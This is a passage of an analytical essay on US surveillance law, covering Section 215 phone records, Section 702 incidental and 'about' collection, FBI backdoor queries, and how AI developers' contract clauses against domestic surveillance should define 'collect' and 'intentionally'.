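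That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court orders behind the programme. Clapper then told the NBC journalist Andrea Mitchell to picture an enormous electronic library. To him, collecting Americans' data "would mean taking the books off the shelf" and reading them. Later that month he gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a different explanation, writing that he hadn't thought of the phone records programme. He apologised for his "clearly erroneous" answer.

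These explanations don't fit together well, since the library analogy makes his answer technically true and the apology concedes that it was false. The analogy was a poor defence anyway. Wyden had asked about any type of data, and said that his office had sent Clapper the question a day in advance. And when the government first asked the FISC to approve the programme in 2006, it described its plan as collecting phone records in bulk, using "collecting" to mean acquiring the records, whether or not anyone looked at them.

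The oversight board reported on the programme in January 2014 and split three to two. The majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA received them, and the majority thought that records of everybody's calls could not meet the statute's relevance requirement. It also concluded that the statute let the FBI, not the NSA, receive the records. The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and it recommended ending the programme.

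Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. They considered the government's reading of the statute reasonable and noted that many FISC judges had accepted it. Brand stressed that the records had no names attached. Both thought the majority had measured the programme's value too narrowly because, for example, ruling out a domestic connection to a foreign plot is useful even if it never leads to an arrest. They supported some immediate limits, including the cut from three hops to two.

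The courts mostly sided with the majority on the statute. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The government had argued that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) couldn't sue because it couldn't show that anyone had looked at its records. The court held that taking the records was enough, and noted that every query made a computer search all of them. The judges accepted that using a machine "might lessen the intrusion", but held that the ACLU could still object to it. The ruling concerned who may sue, so it doesn't define collection for other purposes, but it is the closest that a major decision on the programme came to holding that machine reading counts.

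In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), a San Diego taxi driver, Basaaly Moalin, and three others appealed their convictions over $10,900 sent to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. Officials had presented his case as the programme's success story. A federal appeals court in California held that the programme broke the statute and said it may well have been unconstitutional. But it upheld the convictions, finding that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. It added that officials' public statements about the programme's role in the case did not match the classified record. Neither court finally decided the Fourth Amendment question.

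### When only a machine reads it

Language models make the question harder because they can read the messages themselves, while the NSA's software compared phone numbers. Suppose an agency takes in ten million messages overnight. A model reads them all and gives an analyst the ten that look most important, and no person ever opens the rest. How many messages has the agency collected?

| Rule | What starts collection | Messages collected by morning |
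|---|---|---|
| Pentagon rule, 1982 | An employee receives the data for use, in intelligible form | Ten or ten million, depending on whether the model's reading counts as an employee's use |
| NSA directive, 2011 | Someone tasks or selects identified communications | Probably ten |
| Pentagon manual, 2016 | The agency receives the data | Ten million |

The older rules assume that a person will eventually read the communications. The NSA's 2011 appendix describes processing as turning a communication into an intelligible form "intended for human inspection". But a model can work directly on raw audio, or on strings of numbers that no human could understand. Under a definition like this, the agency could use a model to extract everything of interest from a phone call without ever having processed it.

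Even the 2016 manual has a gap. According to Lee and colleagues, it does not count information as collected if it only momentarily passes through an agency's computer system. That exclusion might cover messages that the model reads as they stream past but does not save, leaving only the ten as collected. The drafters presumably had routine data traffic in mind, though, and I expect most readers would think that analysing a message is more than letting it pass.

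 An agency lawyer could still argue that the other 9,999,990 messages were never collected.

The government argues that collection starts late, partly because of how messages travel. Lee and colleagues quote Robert Litt, then the top lawyer in the Director of National Intelligence's office, who said in 2015 that wiretappers used to clip onto a single target's phone line, but digital messages now travel mixed together. An agency looking for Viktor's email on a cable has to take in other people's email too, at least briefly. If that counted as collecting, a rule against collecting Americans' messages would be nearly impossible to obey.

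Counting information as collected when it is received can also lead analysts to read more of it. The 1982 rule gave agencies 90 days to work out whether they could keep information about an American. If the 90 days had started on receipt, analysts would have had to open many messages just to find out which ones to delete.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that nobody's privacy suffers until a human looks. He wrote that sifting by computer keeps most private data away from intelligence officers, and that a computer "is not a sentient being". This argument was more persuasive when software mainly matched keywords. A model can work out a writer's religion or politics from her email and rank her against everyone else. If an analyst asks for the ten people most likely to organise a strike, the model has to assess millions, and the ten it names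 are not protected by the fact that no human read the others' mail.

Critics also worry about what an agency could do later with messages it has stored but not read. By then, someone may have a different question or worse motives. People who know this may be more careful about whom they call. And if information counts as collected only some time after the agency obtains it, few safeguards apply in the meantime, as with the encrypted recording that an agency could store indefinitely. The Brennan Center would avoid these problems by treating "collection", "acquisition", "interception" and "gathering" as the same thing.

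The critics have the better argument on whether machine reading should count as collection. Since 2016, the Pentagon has used a definition under which collection starts early, so such a definition is workable. But in the Pentagon's manual, collecting information mostly triggers duties, such as deciding within a set time whether to keep it, whereas under a developer's ban it would be a breach. A definition that works well for the manual could easily be too broad for the ban.

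### What a collection clause has to define

If a developer's ban on collection copied the Pentagon's 2016 definition, it would not cover the analyst with 300 names, because collection would be over before anyone started the model. Under the NSA's 2011 definition, one could at least argue that picking out those Americans' messages was a form of selection. So the Pentagon's definition can do less to restrict what an agency does with a model, even though it better protects Americans from the agency.

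The clause therefore has to cover the model's access to data as well as the agency's. Anthropic's privacy rule does some of this, since it covers "gain access" as well as "collect". But Anthropic's surveillance rule refers to "previously collected data" without defining "collected", so a lawyer could argue that messages nobody has selected or read don't qualify. That argument isn't strong, but one more sentence in the policy would rule it out.

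A usable definition might read:

> Collecting information about a person means obtaining it or gaining access to it, by any means and from any source. Access by software alone counts, even if nobody reads or keeps the information. Information includes records about a communication as well as its contents. This definition applies even if a law or an agency's manual defines "collect" differently.

"Gain access" covers the 300 summaries, and "obtain" covers the encrypted recording. The words about software cover the ten million messages, including the version in which the model reads a live stream and saves almost nothing. The reference to records about communications covers phone records, whose collection officials often defended on the ground that they contained no conversations. The last sentence matters because the Pentagon changed its definition in 2016 by issuing a manual, without a vote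 in Congress, and could change it back the same way.

But this definition is very broad. A model that checks an agency's incoming email for viruses would be collecting information about everyone who wrote in, and so would a model that translates Viktor's inbox. A ban on all collection in this sense would rule out most intelligence work and much office work, so the clause also needs to specify whose information it protects and which purposes it forbids.

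## Are Americans under surveillance when their messages are swept up with a foreigner's?

Section 702 forbids the agencies to target Americans, so they collected nearly all the Americans' messages they hold by targeting someone else. If Dana, an American, emails Viktor, a foreigner the NSA is watching, the government gets a copy of her email and an analyst may read it. In the ordinary sense of the word, her email is under surveillance. An agency lawyer would say that the government is surveilling only Viktor. A developer's ban has to choose between these two readings, and which one it adopts often depends on a word like "intentionally".

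### Three ways to get an American's email

Dana's case is incidental collection. The term also covers messages between two foreigners that discuss an American. The oversight board explained in its July 2014 report on Section 702 that the agencies may keep and use such messages, subject to their rules.

Inadvertent collection is collection by mistake. If the NSA targets a phone number that it believes belongs to an arms dealer in Turkey, and the number turns out to belong to a student in Texas, the rules generally require the agency to destroy what it collected.

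Reverse targeting means aiming at a foreigner in order to reach an American. Suppose an agency wants to read the email of an activist in Chicago but has no grounds for a court order. It targets her cousin in Lisbon instead, though it has no interest in the cousin's own messages. This is illegal, but from the outside it looks exactly like incidental collection, because the agency collects the same files and only its purpose differs.

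The ban on reverse targeting is also narrow, applying only when "the purpose" is to target "a particular, known person" believed to be in the United States. An agency with some real interest in the cousin could argue that the activist wasn't the purpose. An agency that targets a foreign charity to find out which Americans write to it has no particular, known American in mind. The government reads the law more strictly than the text requires by also refusing to reverse-target Americans abroad. But the Attorney General writes the guidelines that put the ban into practice, and the FISC receives them without having to approve them.

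### Why nobody has counted the Americans

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. These figures only roughly match the number of people targeted. The agencies count each address or phone number as a separate target until they learn that one person uses several, which raises the total. A target can also be a whole organisation, which lowers it.

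The same report estimates that the government targeted 49 US persons in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require probable cause. It has no figure for the Americans who were in contact with the 349,823 foreigners. If each target had exchanged messages with just one American, and no two targets shared a contact, the total would be about 350,000. The true number could be much higher, since targets can have ordinary American friends. A Brennan Center explainer reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the example of a journalist in London whom the NSA targets because British officials talk to him. The NSA would then also collect the messages his American relatives and colleagues send him.

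Senator Dick Durbin, who had the explainer reprinted, told the Senate in April 2026 that the programme sweeps in "millions—potentially billions" of Americans' communications. He didn't explain how he reached that figure. In 2011 the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. If one in a hundred had an American at one end, that would be 2.5 million a year, but no public evidence shows whether that rate is close to correct.

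The agencies have given a fairly good reason for not counting the Americans whose messages they collect. An email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, and analysts check the nationality of targets, not of everyone who writes to them. To find out whether a correspondent is American, someone would have to research a person whose email might otherwise never have been opened. In 2012 the intelligence agencies' inspector general told two senators that, in the NSA's view, such a review would itself violate Americans' privacy. In 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that an accurate count remained infeasible and that attempting one would take analysts away from their work.

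There are several ways around this problem. The oversight board suggested in 2014 that the NSA count five easier things each year:

1. phone calls it acquired with one caller in the United States;
2. internet communications from the cables that began or ended there;
3. communications that analysts happened to identify as involving Americans in their normal work;
4. queries using Americans' names or addresses;
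5. occasions when it shared non-public information about Americans.

The government now publishes figures on the last two subjects. For example, ODNI reports that in 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 US persons' identities to other agencies that requested them, nearly double the previous year's total. It attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical American infrastructure, so many of those identified were presumably victims, and some were companies. The figure is useful, but it gives very little indication of how many people like Dana are in the database.

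A second method is to read a random sample and scale up the result, as the NSA did for the FISC in 2011. *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), a post on emptywheel, a blog that follows surveillance law closely, argues that the speed of that work shows rough estimates are feasible. The Princeton computer scientists Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed a third method in 2022. Email companies know roughly where their users are, so a cryptographic protocol could compare their records with the NSA's and produce only a total, without either side seeing the other's list.

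The privacy objection is reasonable against identifying every person in the database, but much weaker against sampling a few thousand messages, and weaker still against the Princeton method. The complaint about accuracy is odd, because the government already publishes what it calls a good-faith estimate of the number of its targets and could label a figure for Americans the same way.

### Cables, mentions and bundles

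Most Section 702 data comes from companies like Viktor's email provider. In 2011 about 9% of the internet communications came instead from the companies that run the internet's main cables. The NSA calls this upstream collection. The agency gives the company a selector, such as Viktor's address. Equipment on the cable discards traffic that looks purely domestic, scans the rest for the selector and keeps whatever matches. Only the NSA receives the raw results.

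Until 2017 the equipment scanned the whole message for the selector, including the body. The selector had to be something specific, like an email address, and couldn't be a name. Suppose Dana had emailed her brother in Toronto, given him Viktor's email address and asked him to follow up with Viktor about the container. Neither Dana nor her brother was a target, but the NSA could have acquired the email because it contained Viktor's address and was therefore "about" a target. In 2008 the FISC accepted the government's view that Viktor was still the only target, since the purpose of acquiring the email was to learn about him.

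If Dana's brother had lived in Miami, the filter should have discarded the email as domestic. But internet traffic doesn't always take the shortest route, so an email between two Americans can pass through a foreign server, and then the filter could miss it.

The NSA could also collect unrelated messages, because data often crosses the internet in batches, as when someone opens a webmail account and the service sends many messages at once. The NSA calls such a batch a multi-communication transaction. If one message in the batch contained Viktor's address, the equipment took the whole batch, because it generally couldn't separate the messages. A note from the brother's doctor could end up at the NSA because it was in the same inbox as the email about the container.

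### What the FISC decided in 2011

The NSA had been collecting bundles since before the FISC first approved the Section 702 programme in 2008, but the government did not make this clear to the court until May 2011. It also told the court that the NSA had never found a wholly domestic message (one whose sender and recipients were all in the United States) in its upstream data. The NSA then manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had acquired in six months. The sample contained 5,081 bundles, ten of which included a wholly domestic message.

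From this, the FISC concluded in October 2011 that the NSA was acquiring between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. The NSA gave no estimate for messages that travelled alone, so Judge John Bates worked one out:

- About 90% of the 13.25 million transactions were single messages, or 11.925 million.
- Ten bundles out of 5,081 is 0.197%.
- Applying that rate to the single messages gives about 23,000 in six months, or 46,000 a year.

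The 46,000 figure is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. It is based on the assumption that a single message is as likely to be domestic as a bundle is to contain a domestic message, but the NSA expected single messages to be domestic less often. However, the figure excludes messages with an American at only one end. Bates thought the bundles also brought in tens of thousands of communications a year from people protected by the Fourth Amendment who had little or no relationship to any target.

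The law required procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent the NSA from intentionally acquiring messages it knew at the time to be wholly domestic. The government argued that it didn't acquire these messages intentionally, because it didn't want them and had built filters to keep them out. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Gov't Ex Parte Submissions of Reauthorization Certification and Related Procedures*, the government also argued that the collection was incidental rather than inadvertent, because it had meant to take the bundles that contained these messages. The distinction mattered because agencies generally have to destroy what they collect inadvertently.

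Bates rejected this. He wrote that the equipment was working as designed and that, after the NSA's own review, there was "no question" that the government was knowingly acquiring domestic messages. He relied on a general legal principle that people intend a result if they aim at it or know that their actions are substantially certain to cause it. Under that principle, someone who burns down a house for the insurance, knowing that a lodger asleep upstairs will almost certainly die, intends the lodger's death.

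The government won the point anyway, because of different wording in the statute. The ban covered only messages that the NSA knew to be domestic "at the time of acquisition", and its equipment couldn't identify them. The agency knew it was collecting tens of thousands of domestic messages, but not which ones. Bates wrote that the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of the law while complying with the text. This creates a bad incentive, since an agency with better filters would have had a harder time complying.

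The government lost on how it handled the messages after collecting them. Under its proposed rules, a bundle could stay in the database, unmarked, even after an analyst noticed that it contained an unrelated American's email. Bates held that this violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop. The NSA set aside the bundles most likely to contain protected messages, had specially trained analysts check them, and later deleted its older upstream data.

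### The oversight board's report, and the end of "about" collection

The oversight board reviewed the whole programme three years later and judged it much more favourably than the phone records programme. It concluded that the statute clearly authorised collection from companies like email providers and could permissibly be read to allow "about" collection too. It found that the core of the programme, which it described as targeting specific foreigners abroad under court-approved rules, was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and it had seen no evidence of bad faith. It also thought the programme valuable, noting that over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used Section 702 data.

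But the board placed three features "close to the line" of what the Constitution allows: the unknown and possibly large amount of incidental collection, "about" collection, and searches for particular Americans in the stored data. It judged the programme's core reasonable without knowing, even roughly, how many Americans the programme affected, because the government didn't know either.

Its ten recommendations were mostly modest, and none would have stopped the agencies from collecting Dana's email or required a judge to approve Viktor as a target. They called for the NSA to write down why it expects each target to produce foreign intelligence, regularly check whether its cable filters use the best available technology, and study whether it could narrow "about" collection. They also called for the government to tighten the rules for searches about Americans, and to give the FISC random samples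 of targeting decisions and search terms, along with a single collected set of the programme's rules. The rest were to publish the agencies' privacy rules, produce the five counts, and develop a way to measure whether counterterrorism programmes work.

The board accepted that "about" collection was "largely an inevitable byproduct" of collecting targets' own messages. The NSA couldn't automatically distinguish messages that only mentioned Viktor's address from some kinds of traffic that Viktor himself had generated, so if it had stopped collecting those messages, it would also have lost a significant amount of that traffic.

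The NSA gave up "about" collection in spring 2017. Savage (2017), in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case*, explains that the agency had never properly carried out the fix Bates approved. Its analysts had kept searching the upstream data for Americans, which the court's rules forbade. Ending "about" collection also meant far fewer bundles, since the mention of an address no longer brought one in. At first the NSA could have restarted the practice after notifying Congress, but Congress removed that option in 2024. The practice was a trade-off, not inevitable as the board had said, and the agency ended it once the compliance problems became bad enough. A customer who tells a developer that a technical limit makes a rule impossible to follow may also be describing a trade-off.

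### Does an intent clause cover Dana?

OpenAI's amended contract bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The Pentagon understands the ban to cover "deliberate" tracking or monitoring. Suppose a military analyst has lawful access to Viktor's inbox and asks the model to summarize it. The model reads Dana's email, and its summary mentions Dana, her late reply and her husband's heart surgery. Has the analyst broken the rule?

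Critics expect the Pentagon to say that these Americans are not under surveillance. Jake Laperruque argues in Tech Policy Press that when the government surveils Americans under Executive Order 12333, it generally does so on the premise that the surveillance is incidental. A clause limited to intentional surveillance would then not cover most of what people worry about. His example is the US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of them were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking any of them. The 1% is his assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

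The 2011 case supports the critics, because the government's lawyers argued that they hadn't intended something they knew would happen. But Bates rejected that argument. If a court read OpenAI's clause as he read the statute, "intentionally" would include doing something knowing that it will sweep in Americans. The summary of Viktor's inbox might then be a breach, along with a great deal of other foreign intelligence work. The parties probably didn't mean that either, and "deliberate" suggests they had purpose in mind. So the clause could forbid too little or far too much, depending on a definition missing from the published text.

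OpenAI's clause concerns the intent behind using the model, not the intent behind collecting the data, and critics also sometimes confuse the two. If the analyst asks for a summary of everything Dana has written, that is a deliberate use, even though the NSA collected her email incidentally. The same is true of the list of 300 names. The agency would have little success claiming that it didn't mean to look at those Americans, so it would have to argue that searching stored data isn't surveillance. The intent clause is weakest when nobody asks about an American and the model reports on one anyway.

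Deleting the word "intentionally", the obvious fix, would cause serious problems. Under a flat ban on monitoring Americans' communications, an analyst who had the model translate Viktor's inbox would break the rule as soon as the model reached Dana's email. The analyst couldn't remove the Americans first, because someone or something has to read the messages to work out who the Americans are. An honest mistake about the student in Texas would also break the rule, and a report warning an American hospital that foreign hackers were planning to attack it might too.

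No intelligence agency could work under that rule, and few would sign it. An agency that did sign would break the rule every day, and the developer would have to overlook those violations, which would make it harder to object to a serious one.

Defenders of intent clauses are right that a ban needs some allowance for Americans who turn up in a foreigner's messages, but that allowance doesn't require limiting the ban to cases where the customer's purpose is to watch Americans. Lawyers commonly distinguish between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and carelessly, and a contract can use any of these standards. It can also set a stricter rule for reporting information about an American than for reading the message that contains it.

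### A middle wording

A clause along these lines would do both:

> The customer may not use the model in a way that it knows, or should know, will single out a US person or produce information about one. This applies however the customer obtained the data, even if it was targeting someone else at the time. The customer may use the model to analyse a foreign target's communications, including messages from US persons, but the output may include only those details about US persons that a reader needs to understand the foreign intelligence. The customer may not choose a foreign target, or a question about one, in order to learn about US persons. The customer may also carry out surveillance of a US person if a court order naming that person authorises it.

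The analyst could still ask for a summary of Viktor's inbox. The summary could say that a US person had complained about a damaged container, if the container mattered, but it couldn't mention the surgery. The 300 summaries would be a breach unless a court had approved each name. Reading the Lisbon cousin's mail to learn about the activist in Chicago would also be a breach. So would going through the foreign charity's mail to list its American correspondents, since the clause doesn't require a particular, known American. The mistake about the student would not be a breach if the agency had checked properly and stopped once it discovered the error. The last paragraph allows for cases like the 49 Americans whom the government targeted under FISA orders in 2025.

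The clause includes "should know" because of the 2011 ruling. If it covered only what the customer knew, an agency could comply by never checking whether its outputs contained Americans' information. The NSA reviewed 50,440 transactions by hand once a judge pressed it, so a customer could reasonably be expected to sample its outputs periodically.

The weakest part of the clause is its test of what a reader needs. The customer's own staff would apply the test, usually in secret, and the NSA already has a similar rule about when its reports may name Americans. A developer that adopted the test would rely heavily on the agency's judgement, although the clause would extend the test to data from other sources and make a violation a breach of contract.

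The clause also sets no limit on how many inboxes the model may read. Human analysts could never read all the mail of 349,823 targets, so much of what Americans wrote to those targets went unread. A model might read all of it, and the agency could then learn something about a very large number of Americans even if every summary complied with the clause.

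## Is searching data the government already holds a new act of surveillance?

Most of the email agencies collect under Section 702 probably sits unread until somebody searches for it. If an FBI agent types Dana's email address into the database and her message to Viktor comes up, the government learns something about her from a file it may have had for three years. Courts disagree about whether a backdoor search like this needs its own warrant, and one federal trial judge has held that it generally does.

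### The argument for each side

The government's argument starts from the fact that an agency may read what it has lawfully collected. Nobody disputes that an analyst reading through Viktor's inbox may open an email from Dana. Searching for her address is faster, and the analyst will probably read fewer of other people's messages. It would be odd if the law let him read ten thousand emails to find hers but did not let him search for it.

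There is also a practical argument against requiring a warrant for these searches. Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) quotes the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which describes them as often "the first step" in detecting a threat, when the agency may not have probable cause. Suppose a foreign bomb-maker keeps phoning a number in Detroit. The person who answers could be an accomplice, a cousin or an intended victim. The FBI wants to search the number to find out which, but it can't show a judge probable cause until it knows.

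Supporters of a warrant reply that the government was excused from getting one only because its target was a foreigner abroad. Once an agent searches for Dana's name, he is investigating an American, and that reason no longer applies. They also argue that the government can need a warrant to search something it already lawfully holds. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still generally need a warrant to look through it.

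The government's comparison with reading ten thousand emails is also less convincing than it looks. An agent could in theory find Dana's email that way, but no agent would spend a month on it, so her privacy depended largely on how much work it took to look. Search software removed most of that work, and a language model removes much of what was left.

### What counts as a query

Congress first defined "query" in 2018, as using one or more terms to retrieve the unminimized contents of, or data about, Section 702 communications of or concerning US persons. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the oversight board's staff, explains how the agencies apply this definition. A "term" is generally a keyword or an identifier such as a phone number. A US-person query uses a term "reasonably likely to identify" one or more specific US persons.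 The "person" is often a company, and the term can stand for infrastructure such as a power plant.

An FBI search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The agent must have an authorised purpose and a specific factual basis for expecting a result, and must design the search sensibly. Searching for a common surname alone would normally break the rule. In 2024, Congress also banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

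The FBI's standard concerns what the database probably contains, whereas probable cause would require evidence about Dana herself. An agent who has good reason to think that Dana's emails reveal where Viktor ships his containers can search the database for her, even if he is sure she has done nothing wrong.

### What the courts have decided

The main case began in September 2011, when federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only after he was sentenced that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 collection. The trial judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and appealed.

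In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York held that the government could collect an American's emails with a foreign target without a warrant, and could keep doing so after learning that the correspondent was American. But it considered a later search of the stored messages for that American's emails "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in itself. It relied partly on *Riley*, and it also worried that such a large store of messages, searchable on demand, began to resemble a dragnet. The judges thought an FBI search of the FBI's own files was closer to ordinary police work than a search of another agency's much bigger database. They didn't know enough about the searches in this case to rule on them, so they sent the case back to the lower court.

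The trial court's second ruling, from early 2025, went further and held that a search for a US person presumptively needs a warrant. Courts recognise an exception for foreign intelligence, which depends partly on whether getting a warrant would obstruct the government's work. The judge accepted that the exception could apply to these searches but found that the government hadn't met its terms. Agents had run the searches over many months, and nothing suggested urgency. Hasbajrami still lost, because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith and the judge therefore allowed the evidence. He appealed again, and the case was still pending in late April 2026, according to *House Votes to Continue Subverting the Fourth Amendment* (Eddington, 2026), a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

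The FISC disagrees with the trial court. In 2024 it held that the agencies could search for Americans without a warrant, because their procedures as a whole satisfied the Fourth Amendment. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the FISC could keep this view even if Hasbajrami wins on appeal. The agencies could then keep searching, but trial courts in the New York circuit could exclude the results from evidence.

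That would help few people other than defendants. The analyst's 300 summaries would probably never appear in a trial, and Wyden (2026) notes in an April letter to other members of Congress that Americans aren't told when the government searches their communications under Section 702. A developer that waits for the courts to settle the question could wait years for a ruling that covers only trial evidence.

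### Protesters, donors and batch jobs

When searching was easy, FBI agents ran many searches that broke the rules. According to the wiki article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, in March 2017 the FBI ran over 70,000 queries connected with security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings. On one day that December, it searched for 6,800 Social Security numbers. At the worst point, around 2020 and 2021, the Justice Department found more than 278,000 searches that broke the FBI's standard.

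A FISC opinion from April 2022 describes some of the improper searches. Agents searched for 133 people whom police had arrested during the protests and unrest of May and June 2020. An analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, explaining that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to meet the standard. EPIC (2023) quotes the oversight board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that agents also improperly searched for members of Congress, journalists and political commentators.

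The donor search was a batch job, which Lawfare explains is when an agent runs many terms at once under a single justification. One bad judgement can then produce thousands of improper searches. Even after the FBI tightened its rules, an audit covering December 2023 to May 2024 found that 5.29% of the queries reviewed were improper. The figure would have been 1.61% without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

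Many of the other improper searches were probably careless. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's main search system included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, so an agent looking up a name for some other reason could search Americans' private messages without meaning to. A ban limited to intentional surveillance might have missed a large share of these searches. It would have covered the search for the donors, since the analyst chose that list on purpose.

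### The FBI's numbers

The FBI reports far fewer searches now:

| Period | FBI US-person queries | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | Searches, including repeats |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

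The annual figures, which run from December to November, count each search term once. An agent who searches for Dana's email address fifty times adds one to the total, while an agent who searches once each for her name, address and phone number adds three. So the table doesn't show how many Americans the FBI looked up.

The 2021 figures aren't comparable with the later ones. They include repeats, and if the 2022 total had been counted the same way, it would have been about 204,000. The change to the default setting also came halfway through 2021. Almost all of the 3.2 million searches in the first half of that year came from a few batch jobs run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of Russian hackers. From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more terms.

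The fall since 2022 is more informative, but PCLOB doesn't attribute all of it to better behaviour. Agents may be avoiding justified searches because of the paperwork, the constant audits or the risk of discipline. The Justice Department also has anecdotal evidence that some agents read through the data by hand instead of running queries. If an agent finds Dana's email that way, it isn't counted as a query.

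Searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. According to The American Prospect (2026), searches for evidence that might help a criminal defendant, which prosecutors must hand over, rose from 113 to 1,083. If the overall total includes these, they account for about half of its increase. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center suspects that agents are misusing this category. Agents may equally be taking defendants' rights more seriously, and no public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

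The FBI's reported compliance rate was 98.66% in the year after April 2024, but auditors can check only the searches that the FBI has identified as US-person queries.

### The oversight board's 2023 report

In September 2023 the oversight board split three to two over whether a judge should be involved. The majority wanted the FISC to approve each search for an American, with exceptions for consent and emergencies. Sharon Bradford Franklin, then the board's chair, told The Record that the agency would need approval only if a search found something. In 2022, 1.58% of US-person queries returned results.

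That rate gives about 1,900 requests a year for the FBI's 119,383 terms in 2022, and about 117 for its 7,413 terms in 2025. The estimate of 117 is probably too low, because agents who have to justify each search should get results more often. Even so, the court could handle this many requests.

The two Republican members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought the proposal would do little for privacy and could make things worse. *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes their warning that the proposal "would force additional, potentially invasive and unnecessary investigation of U.S. persons". They had a point, because the FBI might have to look into the bank records and friends of the person in Detroit to get approval to read two of his emails. The two members also expected the proposal to make foreign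 plots substantially harder to detect.

Franklin wasn't persuaded that the searches were valuable enough to justify running them without a judge's approval. In a separate statement, which the Brennan Center excerpts, she said the government had many examples of Section 702's value but struggled to find them for US-person queries. The FBI's best cases involved victims, such as a company under attack by foreign hackers. She thought the government could probably show probable cause or use one of the exceptions in those cases.

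The 2026 staff report is more favourable to the government. It says the agencies averted threats to life and infrastructure partly through US-person queries, but the details are classified. It also says that 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 used Section 702 information from the NSA, but that figure covers the whole programme and doesn't show how much searches for Americans contributed. The board didn't vote on the report because it had no quorum. Its one remaining member was Williams, who had dissented in 2023.

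### Congress and the warrant

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted on an amendment to require a warrant for these searches, with exceptions. It failed in a 212 to 212 tie, with both parties split.

Congress instead passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which mostly turned the FBI's existing practices into law. Agents must opt in to search Section 702 data. Before they search for an American, they must also write down their reasons and get approval inside the FBI. The Justice Department must check every search for an American within 180 days.

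Three bills introduced in the 2025–26 Congress (S.3893, S.4082 and H.R.7901) would require a warrant. Wyden's proposal has exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. He writes that he has never heard a convincing national security argument against it. On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the programme for three years without a warrant rule. That bill failed in the Senate the next day, and the House then voted 261 to 111 for the short extension into June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

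In June, seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). In another vote, nineteen Republicans joined most Democrats in defeating renewal (Dragu, 2026, *FISA 702 Defeated*), and Section 702 lapsed. These votes are poor evidence of how many members want a warrant. The Senate's Republican leader had opposed the April bill because it also banned a central bank digital currency, and many Democrats in June objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence chief. As of 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the warrant rule as an open question in the renewal talks.

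### The searches that nobody logged

Meanwhile, the FBI and the courts disagreed about what a query is. From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had a "participants filter". After an agent ran an ordinary search, perhaps for Viktor's address, a drop-down menu listed the people who had been in contact with him and how often each one appeared. The agent could click on Dana's name and read her messages.

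The FBI treated clicking the filter as a way of narrowing results it already had, so agents didn't have to give a reason or get approval, and the system kept no record of the click. Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024, and in February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new query. The FBI switched the filter off, rebuilt it so that each use was logged as a query, and switched it back on. Nobody can now work out how often agents used the old version.

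PCLOB considers the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a law blog that supports the programme, treats the rebuild as settling the matter. The Brennan Center calls the old filter a systematic violation of the 2024 law and argues that the FBI's figure for 2024 is incomplete as a result.

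The staff is right that the filter added no new messages, but this repeats the government's general argument. Dana's email was also in the database before anyone searched for it. The agent may have had an excellent reason for looking at Viktor and none for looking at Dana, and the rules on approval and written reasons exist to make him supply one.

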